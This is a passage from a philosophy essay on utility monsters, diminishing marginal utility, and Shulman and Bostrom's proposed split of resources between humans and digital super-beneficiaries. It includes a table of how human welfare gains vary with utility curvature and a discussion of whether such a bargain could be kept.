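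To see why this is odd, suppose a woman rates the utility of an income of $20,000 at 50, $50,000 at 70 and $200,000 at 90. Her ratings already reflect diminishing returns to money, since the first 20-point improvement takes $30,000 and the next takes $150,000. Now she compares two people at 70 each with one at 50 and another at 90. Both pairs total 140. If she prefers the equal pair, she treats the step from 50 to 70 as worth more than the step from 70 to 90, although her ratings make them equal. According to Greene and Baron, people apply diminishing returns, a sensible rule for goods, to utility itself. They suggest that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

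*The Equality Objection* quotes a later version of the explanation. In it, Greene argues that people are used to quantifying "stuff", such as apples, water or money, but not the quality of experiences, and that when they try to imagine a distribution of well-being, they imagine a distribution of things.

A reader of Nozick could easily make the same mistake. Even if she is told that the monster gets as much from its billionth unit as from its first, she may picture a glutton with a billion helpings and feel that the last one can't matter much. She would then be rejecting a case in which the monster's returns diminish, which Nozick didn't describe. One of Ghatanathoah's commenters suspected a similar confusion. If we can't imagine a real utility monster, our intuitions may be about a being that only claims to be one to get more resources, and we should resist such a being.

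The woman who prefers two people at 70 may instead think that outcome fairer. A prioritarian who understood the difference between utility and money would make the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't show that she has confused them. Sheskin and Baumard (2016) support this reply in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*. They note that people make non-utilitarian judgments about health care, incomes and criminal punishment, and suggest that our moral judgments are generally non-utilitarian, rather than failed attempts to maximize welfare.

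The best evidence of a mistake comes from one of Greene and Baron's experiments with gambles, in which people were risk averse about utility as well as money. A gamble that affects only one person can't give anyone else an unfair share, so fairness does not explain why someone would prefer a certain utility of 70 to an even chance of 50 or 90. But people's similar preferences about distributions could still come from fairness, even if their preferences about gambles come from caution.

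Risk aversion also complicates another commenter's test, under which the monster's utility outweighs everyone else's misery if a typical person would accept near-certain misery for a one-in-seven-billion chance of being the monster. The commenter thought that we should feed the monster if people would accept, and that utility monsters are impossible if no experience could be worth the gamble. But people who are too cautious about utility may refuse the gamble even when the monster's life is good enough to justify it. Anyone who defines utility by the gambles people accept cannot call that refusal a mistake.

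Copying provides a cleaner test of Greene and Baron's explanation. If 790 billion digital minds take 99 per cent of all resources, each gains an ordinary amount of welfare from an ordinary amount of resources, so nobody has to imagine an enormous level of welfare and then discount it. Some people, including Ghatanathoah, still object to sacrificing people for a crowd. The explanation could undermine the intuition against a single ecstatic monster without weakening this objection.

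### What humans would gain from 0.01 per cent

Diminishing returns might also help by making people easy to satisfy. If human welfare is close to its limit at a modest level of wealth, people could give up most of the world's resources and lose little. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get all resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

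For a total utilitarian, they write, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. For ordinary humans, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer. They think it makes sense to reduce the chances of A and B in exchange for a better chance of C. This would hedge against moral error and respect the range of moral views, and it might also be the best deal either side could get.

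The figure for utilitarians assumes that super-beneficiaries have constant returns as a group, as they would if they could keep copying themselves. The figure for humans depends on how quickly human returns fall and how much the world grows. Suppose total wealth grows a millionfold while the human population stays the same. Under A, the average person becomes a million times richer. Under C, humans have 0.01 per cent of the new total, which is a hundred times the world's total wealth today.

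Shulman and Bostrom don't say what baseline they use, but we can count gains over today's level of welfare. If human welfare is logarithmic, A adds ln 10⁶, or about 13.8, and C adds ln 100, or about 4.6. Policy C therefore gives people only a third of the possible gain. If wealth grows by a factor of G, the fraction is

(ln G − ln 10⁴) / ln G = 1 − 4/log₁₀ G.

For this to reach 90 per cent, G would have to be 10⁴⁰.

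The result is very different if welfare is −1/x (a curvature of 2), where x is a person's wealth as a multiple of today's average. Welfare is then −1 today, −0.01 after a hundredfold increase in wealth and almost 0 after a millionfold increase, so C gives people 99 per cent of the possible gain.

The table shows how the result changes with curvature. The values 1.19, 1.26 and 1.34 are Layard and colleagues' lowest, combined and highest survey estimates.

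| Curvature of human welfare | Gain from 0.01% as a share of the gain from everything, after millionfold growth | Growth needed for 0.01% to give 90% of the gain | Human share needed for 90% of the gain, after millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | Never enough | 77% |
| 1 | 33% | 10⁴⁰ | 25% |
| 1.19 | 63% | about 750 million | 1.3% |
| 1.26 | 72% | about 50 million | 0.3% |
| 1.34 | 80% | about 8 million | 0.07% |
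| 2 | 99% | about 100,000 | 0.001% |

On the combined estimate, C falls short of 90 per cent after millionfold growth but reaches it if the world becomes fifty times richer still. Raising the human share to 0.3 per cent would also be enough, and the utilitarian would lose very little by it. But if human welfare is logarithmic, people would need a quarter of all resources. The compromise requires as small a sacrifice as Shulman and Bostrom suggest only if human welfare comes close to satiation, and the survey estimates provide little evidence about people a hundred times richer than today's average.

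Estimates from other methods vary much more. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates curvature from hypothetical choices and reports medians from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on whether the choices concern risk, the timing of consumption, altruism or inequality. At 0.6, a 0.01 per cent share would never give people more than about 2.5 per cent of the possible gain, however much resources grew. At 13.2, it would give them 90 per cent if resources grew about 12,000-fold.

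A gamble makes these percentages easier to understand. If C is worth a third of A, counting from today, a person would be indifferent between becoming a hundred times richer for certain and a one-in-three chance of becoming a million times richer, with no change otherwise. Many people would probably take the certain hundredfold increase even if the chance of the larger prize were 90 per cent. This suggests their welfare is much closer to satiation than the logarithm implies, unless they are being too cautious about utility, as Greene and Baron's subjects seemed to be.

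The value of a 0.01 per cent share also depends on how much growth happens. If the world became only ten thousand times richer, that share would leave people with what they have today, and with any less growth they would be worse off. If there were a hundred times as many humans, even millionfold growth would leave the average person no richer. A fixed percentage therefore protects people less reliably than a guaranteed amount for each person.

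### Bargains between limited and unlimited wants

People may also want resources to serve their moral values, and may still want more for this purpose once their personal wants are satisfied. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish moral views by how much value, on each view, a civilization could achieve with a given amount of resources.

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is an example, since a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that our civilization could affect, so an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Achieving most of that value would also require using the resources for nearly the best possible purpose, because some uses probably produce far more value than others.

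On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, and a civilization may get close to it with a small part of the available resources. But a bounded view can still be hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which is vast and may contain many other civilizations, everything humans do changes that value only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so the view is linear for practical purposes, much like the slow monster with a ceiling of a trillion.

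A view with a low limit on the difference that *humanity* makes is easier to satisfy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it can still be hard to satisfy if it adds up good things and bad things separately, each with its own limit. A vast civilization can then quickly reach the limit on goods, while even a tiny proportion of bad things cancels much of their value. Only views that combine goods and bads before applying the limit seem easy to satisfy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think those views have serious problems.

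These differences determine what the parties can gain from a bargain. Suppose one side has a linear view and the other has wants that satiate quickly, and they would otherwise toss a coin for all the resources. The toss gives each side an expected half of its possible value. If they instead agree on policy C, the linear side gets 99.99 per cent of its possible value and the other side might get 99 per cent, so both do almost twice as well as with the coin.

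Two sides with linear views and different aims gain much less from a deal. Suppose one side wants to fill the universe with machines that experience bliss, while the other thinks such lives are empty and wants people to have friendship, knowledge and achievement. If they split the galaxies equally, each gets half of its possible value, the same as it would get on average from the coin toss. They may still prefer to divide the resources because fighting would waste some, or because they find uses that both sides value.

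This difference matters for policy C because humans could be on either side. A person who wants a comfortable life for herself and her family might do very well with 0.01 per cent of the resources. A person who wants flourishing human civilizations in as many galaxies as possible would value that share at only 0.01 per cent of the whole. On this linear view, she should even reject C if fighting for everything offered slightly more than a 0.01 per cent chance of winning. In an extreme example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone with a linear view prefers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of a wonderful society confined to our solar system.

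Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, warns against concluding that the best futures are therefore very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but powered flight is common because people deliberately aimed for it. The essay also finds that people are unlikely to reach a mostly great future if the target is narrow and nobody is trying to promote what is good overall. So a bargain can achieve most of what is valuable on a linear view only if someone with influence cares about that view and negotiates for it.

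### Keeping the bargain

Once the super-beneficiaries exist, a utilitarian has a reason to break the agreement. If the world's resources could support 10¹⁵ digital lives as good as a human's, then 0.01 per cent of those resources could support 100 billion such lives, more than ten times the present human population. Policy C is 99.99 per cent as good as B, but the difference is still an enormous amount of welfare. A utilitarian would leave humans their share only if breaking the agreement would destroy more welfare than it gained, for example by starting a conflict or making future agreements impossible.

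Shulman and Bostrom consider it harder to maintain an arrangement that protects both humans and digital minds than to describe a future in which both do well. Humans would have to rely on institutions that keep protecting them when digital minds outnumber and outpace them. One option is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design later generations to do the same.

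They also ask whether such an arrangement would be fair to the digital minds, which they test by considering whether we would accept similar rules for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how many they made, or require parents to set aside enough money to support them. If people could copy themselves, no country would let an election go to whoever could afford the most copies. Limits on digital reproduction might be acceptable for the same reasons, and they would stop copying from using up the resources reserved for humans.

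Designing minds to accept a small share each is harder to defend. Parents and schools already teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to genetically engineering children never to question their parents' property rights. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the arrangement would be easier to justify if the digital minds supported it, but they recognize that there may be something wrong with engineering that support. Someone who shares Nozick's concern for separate persons has reason to worry too, since the designers would be shaping some people's wishes to protect others' interests.
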